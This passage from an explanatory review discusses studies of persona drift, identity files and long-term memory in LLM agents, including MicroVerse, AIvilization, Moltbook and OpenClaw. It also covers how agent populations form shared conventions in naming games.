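Without reminders, the personas lost almost three quarters of their initial score, so drift remains large in models from 2026. The percentages in the last column cover only the decline after turn 8, when reminders could begin to take effect. By then, the agents without reminders had lost about 8 of the 20 points they lost in total. This is why agents with specific instructions still ended well below their starting score, despite the 87% in that column.

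Reminding the model of its persona only after the persona had faded gave no reliable advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also usually led to more reminders, with a median of four or five per conversation for both the whole persona and the short reminder. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder across all conversations, but the difference was not significant for strong or moderate personas separately.

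The specific instructions have a clear lead, but part of it may arise because the model that wrote them was given the agent's scores on the same 18 items that the judges then used to measure success. The model also had the recent conversation and an extra round of reasoning, and Leins and colleagues did not test these three factors separately. An agent that follows an instruction to fidget may score well and still imitate a restless student poorly. The experiment also did not include real students, who might talk less about their symptoms as a conversation goes on too.

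Reminders seem to have helped only briefly. When the whole persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over those that did not, though the intervals without reminders include the steep early decline. The final rating came just after the last scheduled reminder, so it may overstate how well the fixed schedules worked. Leins and colleagues never gave more than five reminders in a conversation, and it would be useful to test repeating the persona before every reply.

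It is unclear whether drift eventually stops. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied text rewriting and simulated users with a task to complete, and found that drift levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. But the students in Leins and colleagues' experiment were still drifting at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that a task partner keeps bringing up the goal, whereas a friend asking about school has no reason to restate the other speaker's character.

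### Probe questions and the labels on the history

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measured drift without judges. Before a conversation, they asked an agent probe questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. They repeated the questions at intervals during the conversation, converted the answers into embeddings, and calculated

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(E(*A*₀), E(*A*ₜ))

where *A*₀ is the answer before the conversation, *A*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and E turns an answer into its embedding. Answers with the same meaning give a value near 0.

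This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it treats every change as a fault. If Rosa is worried about her trimmer before talking to Emil and he then promises to replace it, her worry should fade. The answers are also a kind of self-report, so an agent could keep giving the right ones while its behaviour changes.

Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of presenting the same history. Agents received either a transcript with standard role labels or one with the same messages in the same order, in which the program labelled each message SELF or PARTNER depending on which agent was about to read it. With GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, the relabelled history reduced drift in eight of nine comparisons. The largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, was on GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions.

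The labels mattered even more for echoing, in which an agent abandons its role and starts to talk like its partner. With the ordinary transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82% of the conversations they sampled, depending on the models. With the relabelled history, they found none. A language-model judge still flagged 3 to 24% of the relabelled conversations, but the annotators disagreed with it.

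Agents can lose track of which character they are playing because the prompt doesn't make clear who said what, even when the history is short. A similar ambiguity may have contributed to the confused identities in LIFELONG-SOTOPIA.

### Agents that became easier to recognise

Some personas last through a long conversation. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated a US appeals court, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B on transcripts of real meetings, adjusting the models' parameters until the models could continue a discussion as a particular judge or councillor would. The agents' prompts also included descriptions, but much of each persona was now in the model's parameters.

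Merrill and Srivastava trained a classifier to guess which participant each line was meant to come from, and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen with only a prompt, but rose by 8 to 10 after fine-tuning. For GPT-OSS, it fell by 14 to 18 points with only a prompt, and after fine-tuning the change ranged from a 5-point fall to a 3-point rise. LLaMA was fairly stable with only a prompt and did slightly worse after fine-tuning. All the fine-tuned agents improved over the meeting on a separate test of whether a line could pass as the real speaker's, but so did several agents that had only a prompt.

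Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the training format may explain the improvement. Each training example contained the preceding discussion followed by the speaker's next contribution, so a prompt with some discussion in it resembles the training examples more than an almost empty one does. But the agents saw at most the last 1,024 tokens, well under a thousand words, and this window filled up early in the meeting. The result therefore does not show that a fine-tuned persona would stay consistent over a history of 20,000 words. Meetings also open with roll calls and set phrases, which may make speakers hard to tell apart at the start, however the model was trained.

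### When models talk only to each other

Two language models in conversation may reinforce each other's habits, whereas people bring in new subjects and object when something sounds odd. To study this, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, assigning one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They converted every contribution into an embedding.

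When both agents ran on the same model, their contributions started out much alike across models, then moved towards an endpoint typical of their own model. Ko and Geiping call these endpoints attractors, after the states a physical system settles into. The pattern also appeared when neither agent had a side to defend, so the roles did not cause it. For example, Grok 4.1 stayed combative, while Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself.

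In mixed pairs, each model usually moved part of the way towards its partner's endpoint. Let **s**_A and **s**_B be the endpoints of models A and B when each talks to itself, and **m**_A the endpoint of A when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (**m**_A − **s**_A) · (**s**_B − **s**_A) / |**s**_B − **s**_A|²

α is 0 if A makes no progress towards B's usual endpoint and 1 if it goes the full distance in that direction. On average, α was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and only 0.27 for Claude Haiku, whose partners also began to comment on the conversation. The models also moved a good deal in other directions, so the result was not a simple average of their usual endpoints. Across 17 pairings, the two endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself.

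Some agents kept their assigned positions better than others. Agents answered a questionnaire about the topic after each turn, and Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to become more neutral whether they had been assigned to support or oppose a statement. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Self-reports can therefore change too, at least when a partner argues back, unlike the neutral listener in *Stable Personas*.

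Many simulations run every agent on the same model. If personas fade towards that model's habits, the agents will become more alike, as they did in Smallville, where everyone ended the day "collaborating". The group may then look stable only because its members have lost their differences. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied between agents. Most of the studies that checked found less variety than among people.

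## Identity files in long-term memory: MicroVerse and Moltbook

In the experiments on long conversations, a designer wrote the persona, and the agent followed it more or less faithfully but could not change it. Many agents that run for weeks instead keep their persona in an identity file, a text about their values and character that the program loads into the prompt in every session. The file is part of the agent's long-term memory, and an agent with permission to edit it can change its own persona in response to its experiences.

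*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents a simple version called soul.py. One file, SOUL.md, contains the agent's personality, values, limits and communication style. The program adds every exchange to a second file, MEMORY.md. OpenClaw, a program for running always-on personal agents, also uses a SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenClaw's default text, which includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The text also includes a request to tell the user about any change to the file.

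A fixed file gives the agent a stable reference point, but experience can then affect its behaviour only through its other memories. An editable file lets the agent's character develop, but it can also turn a passing event into a lasting trait. Suppose Rosa's file describes her as "generous", and after the quarrel over the trimmer she changes that to "generous to people who look after things". A memory of the quarrel would mainly affect how she treats Emil, whereas the new description would affect how she treats every neighbour who asks for a tool. Emil's apology two meetings later would not undo the edit unless Rosa revised her file again.

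Some designs combine an identity that agents can edit with one they can't. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, each agent can freely edit its own copy of a shared persona, but only a human can publish changes to the shared version, from which new agents start. MicroVerse, a simulation built to study how agents revise their identities, gives each agent a fixed profile and an editable one.

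### MicroVerse: an original self and a current self

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents in a desert where water is scarce. Every agent uses 1, 2 or 3 units of water per turn, or tick, depending on the experiment, and an agent with no water dies. A device at the centre supplies about 37 units per tick, but 25 agents using 2 units each need 50. The agents can move, talk, trade, search for supplies or attack each other. Their personas range from Veyra, a medic who will not refuse aid to the dying, to Mire, who has no moral boundaries. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

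Each agent has an original profile, which never changes, and a current profile, which starts as a copy of it. Both list the agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the prompt includes both on every tick.

The agents write their own memories and rate the importance of each from 1 to 10. When the ratings of new memories add up to a set threshold, the program starts a reflection, much as in Smallville, but the agent may also rewrite its current profile. The reflection prompt includes both profiles, a selection of important memories, an instruction to revise the current profile only if these experiences have genuinely changed the agent, and a note that most reflections change nothing.

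To see how the threshold affected revisions, Ng and colleagues ran the simulation once at each of three settings, with 40 ticks per run and a water cost of 2 units.

| Threshold | Agents that changed their identity (of 25) | Mean tick of first change | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Lower thresholds produced more changes and earlier ones, but much of the difference arises because agents need fewer memories to reach a lower threshold. An agent that rates its memories at 5 on average needs 8 of them to reach a threshold of 40 and 30 to reach 150, which leaves little time in a run of 40 ticks. Many agents also died before they could reflect. The mean of 35.0 comes from a single agent.

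Ng and colleagues therefore conclude that the threshold controls how often agents can revise themselves, but they are more cautious about whether it affects the direction of change. The ruthless personas gained a net two boundaries protecting others at thresholds of 40 and 80, and none at 150. Only eight of the 75 agent histories contained any revision, too few to tell whether frequent reflection changes the character agents develop or only how soon they develop it.

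### What the agents wrote about themselves

An earlier pilot shows more clearly what agents add to their profiles. It used a threshold of 60 and had nine runs of up to 300 ticks, three at each water cost. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale, a water trader who is "constitutionally allergic to charity", revised his profile five times in one run without completing a trade. By the end, the profile described him as "capable of self-deception".

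This apparent self-knowledge may come from the prompts or the underlying model rather than from hardship. Ng and colleagues never mention self-deception in the prompts, but they ask the agent to compare its present self with its original one, and they end the general instructions by inviting it to "become whoever you become". Claude Haiku 4.5 may write this way when asked to reflect on its character. Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant suggests a related possibility, that a ruthless persona acquires scruples because the underlying model has them. Ng and colleagues did not run a control without personas, so they cannot separate these explanations from an effect of scarcity. They propose hiding the original profile during reflection to test whether seeing both versions encourages agents to report a change.

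Counting boundaries can also overstate moral progress. In one pilot run, the ruthless personas gained a net nine boundaries. After Ng and colleagues merged close rewordings and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one. Mire added five boundaries, only one of which protected anybody else. The sorting relied on keywords and one person's corrections, and no independent raters checked it.

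Survival also affects the sample. Hale died before his first reflection in six of the nine pilot runs, so the account of his growing self-awareness comes from a run in which he survived unusually long. Agents that died early may have been just as capable of revising themselves.

The main limitation is that MicroVerse measures what agents write in their profiles, which may differ from what they do. The simulation does not enforce moral boundaries, so an agent can promise never to exploit the desperate and then exploit them on the next tick. The program logs every action, so the logs could show whether agents keep their new promises, but Ng and colleagues leave this check for future work. In *Stable Personas*, agents continued to describe themselves correctly while observers saw their personas fade, so a revised profile is weak evidence of revised conduct. The results also come from one model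 and one set of 25 characters, with a single run at each threshold.

### AIvilization: short-term memory for action, long-term memory for character

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger society in which tens of thousands of agents work, study, trade and talk to each other. The society opened to the public in late August 2025. People create the agents and can give them long-term goals or short commands, or chat with them.

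Short-term memory records which recent actions succeeded or failed, so a failure should affect the agent's next few actions. For example, if an agent could not make a product because it lacked a material, the record helps it repair the plan without starting again. Long-term memory contains a "portrait" with fields for beliefs, values, personality, mood, habits and a diary. After meaningful experiences, especially social ones, the agent reflects on its recent actions and conversations and revises the portrait, so repeated experiences can gradually change its character. The revised portrait then influences which goals the agent chooses.

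Fan and colleagues measured how portraits changed by calculating the cosine similarity between versions, based on their two- and three-character sequences, with more weight given to distinctive sequences. Among 13,173 agents with at least eight portraits, the average similarity was 0.238 between consecutive versions, 0.159 between versions two steps apart and 0.103 between versions four steps apart. The average distance (1 minus similarity) between an agent's first three portraits and its last three was 0.891.

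Fan and colleagues interpret this as an identity that evolves "without being rewritten". The figures show that each portrait resembles the one just before it more than an earlier one, but they are weaker evidence that the agent remains recognisably the same character. Mood and diary entries ought to change, and the measure scores a reworded value much like a new one. Comparing each agent's late portraits with its own early ones and with other agents' early ones would show how much individual character survives.

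Portraits also changed slightly more when people sent their agents many messages. After adjusting for differences between agents and days, Fan and colleagues found that the distance between consecutive portraits was 0.0084 larger in periods with eight or more human messages than in periods with none, which is roughly 1% of the average distance of about 0.76. The messages may not have caused this difference, because people may send more of them when something important is happening to their agent.

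None of this tests the division between short-term and long-term memory. Fan and colleagues' ablations removed parts of the planning system and left memory intact, so they can show that planning helped agents study and produce goods, but not that revising a portrait made their social behaviour more consistent. One could test this by freezing some agents' portraits and comparing how consistently they and the other agents treat the same acquaintances over several weeks.

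### Moltbook: many conversations, little lasting influence

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in communities devoted to different subjects. Many run on OpenClaw and have their own SOUL.md files. Because the agents' owners choose the models, files and instructions, researchers can use Moltbook to observe agents outside a laboratory, but they usually cannot see the agents' prompts.

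In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether these agents adapt to one another as people in a community do. Their data cover less than two weeks, from the launch to 8 February 2026, and include about 290,000 posts and 1.84 million comments.

They first examined the network as a whole by converting each post into an embedding and averaging the embeddings for each day. These daily averages soon became almost identical, while individual posts remained quite different. The network therefore had a stable mix of subjects without all the agents writing about the same thing. This is a weak kind of group stability, because the average of thousands of posts can stay the same even if no agent influences any other.

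For each agent with at least ten posts, Li and colleagues then compared the first half of its posts with the second:

drift = 1 − cos(**c**_early, **c**_late)

where **c**_early and **c**_late are the average embeddings of the two halves. Drift was modest and was smallest among the most active agents. Part of that pattern is statistical, since an average of 200 posts fluctuates less than an average of five. But the changes also had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.

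Another test concerned votes. Suppose an agent's posts about gardening are popular and its posts about cryptocurrency are not. If it responds to approval, its next posts should move towards gardening and away from cryptocurrency. Li and colleagues took ten posts at a time, averaged the most popular 30% and the least popular 30%, and compared both averages with the agent's next ten posts:

net progress = (*d*(next, unpopular) − *d*(current, unpopular)) − (*d*(next, popular) − *d*(current, popular))

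Here *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and a positive result means the agent moved towards approval. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes.

Li and colleagues also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's posts became no more similar to the one it had commented on. They call this "interaction without influence" and say the agents have strong individual inertia.

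No lasting leaders emerged either. For each day, Li and colleagues calculated PageRank, a score that is high for agents who receive comments from other high-scoring agents. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they differed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those had comments naming a user or post, and only one received valid recommendations, which were inconsistent with each other.

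### How far the Moltbook findings reach

The tests for drift, votes and comments gave consistent results, which are good evidence that most agents did not change their subjects or wording much in response to others. They are less informative about other kinds of social behaviour, since an agent might learn to distrust a particular user, or stop replying to insults, without changing what it posts about. An agent can also respond to votes only if its program includes them in the prompt, and the public record does not show whether it does.

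The 45 questions are weaker evidence because two thirds of them received no comments, and an unanswered question doesn't show whether agents agree. Since 81% of posts on the platform did receive comments, these posts or their timing may also have been unusual.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable structure and consensus to the absence of a shared social memory. This is a reasonable hypothesis, because human communities have common stories, archives and reputations, and an agent that joins a discussion without any of these has little reason to defer to anyone. But the researchers did not vary memory in the study. They also inferred the absence of shared memory partly from the agents' failure to name the same influential users, so it is nearly circular to explain that failure by the lack of shared memory. A proper test would compare communities whose agents have a common record of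 past discussions with communities whose agents have only their own notes.

OpenClaw's memory rules suggest another explanation. In the default instructions that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, from a version released in April 2026, an agent starts each session by reading its SOUL.md and its notes from that day and the day before. It loads its curated long-term memory only in direct conversation with its owner, to avoid revealing private information to strangers. An agent on a social network might therefore have its whole identity file in the prompt but only two days of notes about its interactions. This could keep its character steady, with little influence from other agents. This explanation is a conjecture, because owners can change the rules and nobody has established how most Moltbook agents used their memories.

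It is also unclear how many independent agents there were. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites other analyses suggesting that a large share of the reported 1.5 million accounts may have come from a single network source. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people prompted much of it. In Li and colleagues' data, the ten busiest commenters wrote about 42% of all comments. The busiest wrote 166,624, around ten a minute for the whole period. An account that comments at this rate is unlikely to base its replies closely on what it is answering.

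Some research on Moltbook has found change rather than inertia. Brach and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kind of content that received upvotes. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result on votes, perhaps because the studies used different agents or measured change differently. Agreement may also be difficult to reach on a large, open platform, since much smaller populations of agents can settle on conventions in simple naming games.

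### Changing the personality file

Wilson and colleagues could inspect their agents because they ran them themselves. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and varied the personality file, the model or the operating rules. None of the agents had permission to edit its SOUL.md.

Four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with different personality files. Oracle, whose file called for rare and cryptic statements, averaged 9 words per post or comment. Explainer, whose file encouraged full explanations, averaged 261, and the agent with the default file averaged 92. Contrarian used about 33 words or phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, three times as many as the default agent. The model also affected length. An agent with the default file averaged 216 words when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

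These large differences show that a personality file can continue to affect an agent among strangers. However, the study measured behaviours close to those the files instructed. Oracle's file, for example, banned questions, and Oracle asked none. Wilson and colleagues also averaged each agent's behaviour over the week, so their results do not show whether Contrarian was still as argumentative on the seventh day as on the first.

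In another part of the experiment, they varied whether agents kept memory files between sessions and how freely they could act.

| Agent | Freedom to act | Memory files | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Yes | 89 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Drifter | High | No | 66 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Yes | 85 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | No | 93 | 5.3 | 11 |

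Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost visited so many communities because, without memory, it formed no habits. But Drifter had no memory either and visited fewer communities than Maverick. Each condition had only one agent, so these differences could be due to chance in what each agent read. OpenClaw also kept a continuous session for each agent between activations, summarising older material when the context window filled up. The agents without memory files may therefore have had some of their past in the prompt.

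The comparison between personality and memory is also uneven. The personality files contained direct instructions about how to write, while the memory setting only determined whether an agent could consult its past, so the larger effect of personality on word counts is unsurprising. A fairer test of memory would examine behaviour that depends on the past, such as whether an agent recognises someone who deceived it three days earlier.

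### When the file and the behaviour come apart

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an earlier version of an agent's editable identity file is enough to undo a change for the worse. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini started with a description that emphasised caution and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original description while keeping the memories. GPT-4.1 rated the agent's answers to five tasks, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious payment.

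The score for decisiveness was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one, whether or not the agent had memories. After Tallam restored the original, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The answers also matched the restored description poorly, scoring 3.6 compared with 7.0 before the edit. Rosa could have the same problem if she changed her description back to "generous" while her memories still included a resolution never to lend tools again.

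A more innocent explanation is that the agent may have been trying to please its users, who repeatedly asked for speed and confidence while it was accumulating memories. It could remember those requests even with a cautious description in its prompt. Tallam did not test an agent that met the same users with the original description throughout, so the 68% may include a good deal of ordinary adaptation to users' wishes. Five tasks and one model family are also a small basis for a general estimate.

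Paul, the assistant in Fraile Navarro's October 2026 study, had the opposite problem. Its identity text was unchanged, but the program loaded it only on the first turn. In a follow-up experiment, Fraile Navarro removed the name Paul from the user's message. None of the ten agents then spoke of Paul as a third party, and their conversation seemed normal. When he asked who was speaking, all ten identified themselves as Claude. Using the name had exposed a change that a user might otherwise never have noticed.

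The messaging software could also hide the failure. Paul's scheduled checks used a standard code to report that nothing needed attention, and the software discarded messages that contained only this code. It would have discarded nine of the 37 failed replies to a human, so the user would have received no reply. It would have removed the code from the end of another 19, even though the code was the clearest sign that the agent had mistaken the user for an automated check.

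Restoring Paul's description brought the persona back at once, but restoring the original description in Tallam's experiment did not. This may be because Paul's earlier conversations fitted the restored description, while Tallam's agent had accumulated its memories under a different one. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as giving the same agent its original description again with either matching or conflicting memories.

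OpenClaw users independently reported the loading fault three months after the incident with Paul. In response, the developers made the program load the identity text on every turn by default, but kept the old behaviour as an option. Fraile Navarro had traced the fault through the program's source code and confirmed it by recording what the program sent to the model. The system prompt contained 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second.

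## The naming game: how memory length affects shared conventions

The agents on Moltbook showed little sign of agreeing on anything, but researchers could not control what the agents remembered. Agreement is much easier to study in the naming game, where two agents meet, each picks a name for the same thing, and they succeed if the names match. Any name works if others use it too, so a name that everyone ends up using is a convention, like driving on the left. No agent gains by picking a different name from its partner, so agents have no incentive to defect.

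In the classical naming game, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Agents interact only in pairs, but the whole population ends up with a single word. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the time this takes as proportional to *N*^(3/2) for *N* agents when any two can interact. Four times as many agents therefore need about eight times as many interactions.

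When two agents in the classical game agree on a word, they forget all their others. Language-model agents usually get a window of recent interactions instead, so an outdated choice stays in the prompt until newer interactions replace it.

### Agreement among 24 agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave the first demonstration with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (preprint 2024). They ran groups of 24 agents, in which any two could meet. When two met, each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

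An agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a game with a single partner and never mentioned a group, so the agent read its history as the record of one rather erratic partner, even though the five entries could come from five different agents.

Groups of agents running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on one letter within about 15 population rounds, where a round is longer for larger groups. Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. Remembering five interactions was therefore enough for agents to form a shared convention, at least when any agent could meet any other.

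### Preferences that appear only in groups

Llama 3 agents choosing from the whole alphabet strongly preferred A before they had any memories, and their groups always settled on A. The agents' initial preference explains this result, but some groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave agents only the letters Q and M. The table shows which letter agents chose first, when their memory was empty, and which letter their groups finally adopted.

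| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

The evidence is weakest for Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The other three results can't plausibly be due to chance.

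The preference arises from how a model reads its memories, so testing the model with an empty memory would not have revealed it. After one success, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated the successful letter, and after one failure it almost always switched to its partner's letter. In both cases it treated Q and M alike, but after two failures it did not. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45% of the time, although the two rates would be equal if the model had no preference. A slight excess of M then made successes with M more common, which increased the excess further.

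Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, that interaction can also strengthen or reverse a preference. They replaced the agents with a table of each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are only 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones at the start, so the simulations take little compute. Single Llama agents choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As groups grew, their choice became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement adopted the same word.

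Most conventions were stable once every agent's memory contained only that convention, but some were much easier to overturn than others. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started a Llama 3.1 group with only the letter Q in every memory, the group switched to M without any outside pressure. In other groups, they added committed agents, which always played the other letter. One committed agent in a group of 48 was enough to overturn Q among Llama 3 agents, while overturning M among Llama 2 agents took 16 in a group of 24.

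### Sixteen agents with two, five or ten memories

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied the memory length and restricted who could meet whom. They placed 16 agents on a network where each had three neighbours. In every round, the program picked one of the 24 connections at random and had the two connected agents play. The agents again chose from ten letters, with the same points. They ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model well behind today's best, and answered with only a letter, without reasoning first. The model showed no significant preference for any letter when asked 2,000 times without any memory.

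An agent remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Each round involved two of the 16 agents, so an agent played about once every eight rounds and its memory covered roughly the last 16, 40 or 80 rounds. The prompt did not identify partners, so an agent could not learn to use different letters with different neighbours.

Four of the eight networks, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call "decentralised", had short paths between agents and few clusters, which are groups where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. The other four, which they call "centralised", had longer paths and more clusters. The name "centralised" is a little misleading, because no agent in any network had more connections than another. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds, for a total of 432 runs.

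| Networks | Memory length | Matching choices in the last 50 rounds | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Agents coordinated well under all six conditions, given that two random choices would match 10% of the time. But longer memory lowered the final success rate on both kinds of network, more so on decentralised ones. It also left more letters in use at the end. At every memory length, centralised networks kept more letters than decentralised ones.

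The shortest memory tested gave the best final coordination here, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test memory lengths of zero or one. An agent with no memory could not learn anything from its partners, so the best length may still be intermediate, as it was for students in a social dilemma, though lower than five.

### Why ten memories make an agent slow to change

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert explain the agents' choices with fictitious play, a simple model of learning from the theory of games. A player assumes that its next partner will choose each option as often as partners did in the past, and picks the option with the highest expected score. If *b* is the share of remembered partner choices that were a given letter, that letter's expected score is

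*U* = 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50

Suppose an agent's last ten partners chose M seven times and then P three times. M scores 150 × 0.7 − 50 = 55 and P scores 150 × 0.3 − 50 = −5, so the agent stays with M. An agent that remembers only the last two interactions sees only P, so P scores 100, M scores −50, and the agent switches to P. An agent that remembers five sees two M's followed by three P's. P scores 40 and M scores 10, so this agent also switches.

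Because *U* always rises with *b*, the rule amounts to picking the letter that partners chose most often. An agent whose memory contains only M needs six P's to switch if it remembers ten interactions, three if it remembers five, and two if it remembers two. At one game every eight rounds, switching takes about 48, 24 and 16 rounds respectively. If its neighbours really have moved to P, the agent that remembers ten interactions will keep failing for much longer, and each failure also adds another M to a neighbour's memory.

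To test whether the agents really chose this way, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared fictitious play with reinforcement learning, in which a player prefers whatever has earned it the most points on average. The two rules often agree, but they differ when an agent has just played M twice and its partners played P both times. Fictitious play predicts that the agent will play P next. Reinforcement learning predicts only that it will give up M, because M has averaged −50 points and the nine untried letters all count as 0.

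To compare the rules, they converted the expected scores into probabilities:

probability of letter *i* = exp(*U_i*/*τ*) / Σ_*j* exp(*U_j*/*τ*)

A small *τ* makes the best letter almost certain to be chosen, while a large one spreads the choices out. *τ* was fitted separately to each run. Fictitious play gave the agents' actual choices higher probability at all three memory lengths. Its advantage was largest at a memory length of two, where an agent has had little chance to try different letters.

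The agents therefore seem to have responded more to what their partners did than to their own earnings. But the fitted rule gives every remembered interaction the same weight, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test a version that gives more weight to recent ones. They mention that agents allowed to reason might overcome the inertia. In the example above, such an agent could notice that its last three partners all chose P and guess that the neighbourhood had changed.

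### Settling quickly on several letters

The table shows that longer memory slowed settling on decentralised networks but made it almost five times faster on centralised ones, even though it left more disagreement on both.

A run can settle earlier than another without reaching agreement because of how Mehdizadeh and Hilbert defined settling. They counted a run as settled once the number of letters in use never again rose more than 0.5 above its average over the run's last 50 rounds. Suppose one run drops to three letters by round 200 and stays there, while another drops to three by round 200, two by round 400 and one by round 600. The first run settles at round 200 and the second at round 600, but only the second reaches agreement.

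Clusters make it easy for agents to stop converging before they all use the same letter. If Rosa's neighbours are also each other's neighbours and one of them starts using M, the others soon encounter it from several neighbours and succeed with it. A cluster across town may do the same with P. Once an agent's ten memories are mostly M, an occasional P from outside has no effect, so the agents in each cluster keep their letter and the number of letters stays the same for the rest of the run.

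This kind of division hardly shows in the pairwise success rate. For example, two clusters of eight agents might be joined by only two of the network's 24 connections. If one cluster always uses M and the other always uses P, the group will never reach a common convention, but 22 of the 24 connections still produce a match, for a success rate of 92%.

In the clustered networks, agents with two memories changed letters more easily. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that these agents had too little history to commit to a local letter while their neighbours sent conflicting signals. Their runs may have taken long to settle, at 926 rounds on average, partly because one letter was slowly displacing another in some of them. That would fit the smaller number of letters left at the end.

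The result is less secure for decentralised networks than for centralised ones. If a run counts as settled when it stays within one letter of its final average, instead of half a letter, the decentralised settling times for memories of 2, 5 and 10 become 303, 210 and 322 rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe the slowdown as robust to this change, but the time is now shortest for a memory of 5, and the times for 2 and 10 are now nearly the same. The centralised times become 424, 93 and 70 rounds, so longer memory still speeds up settling in those networks.

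### Agents between clusters

An agent's position in its network also mattered. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured betweenness, which is how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others. An agent that connects two clusters has high betweenness. The researchers compared each agent with others in the same network, so differences between networks could not affect the result.

When an agent's betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average, its success rate was about 5 percentage points lower with two memories and 7 points lower with five or ten. This gap appeared in all eight networks. Agents did better than their peers when more of their neighbours were neighbours of each other, which the clustering score measures. When an agent's clustering score was 0.1 higher, its success rate was 2.4 points higher with two memories and 3.9 points higher with ten.

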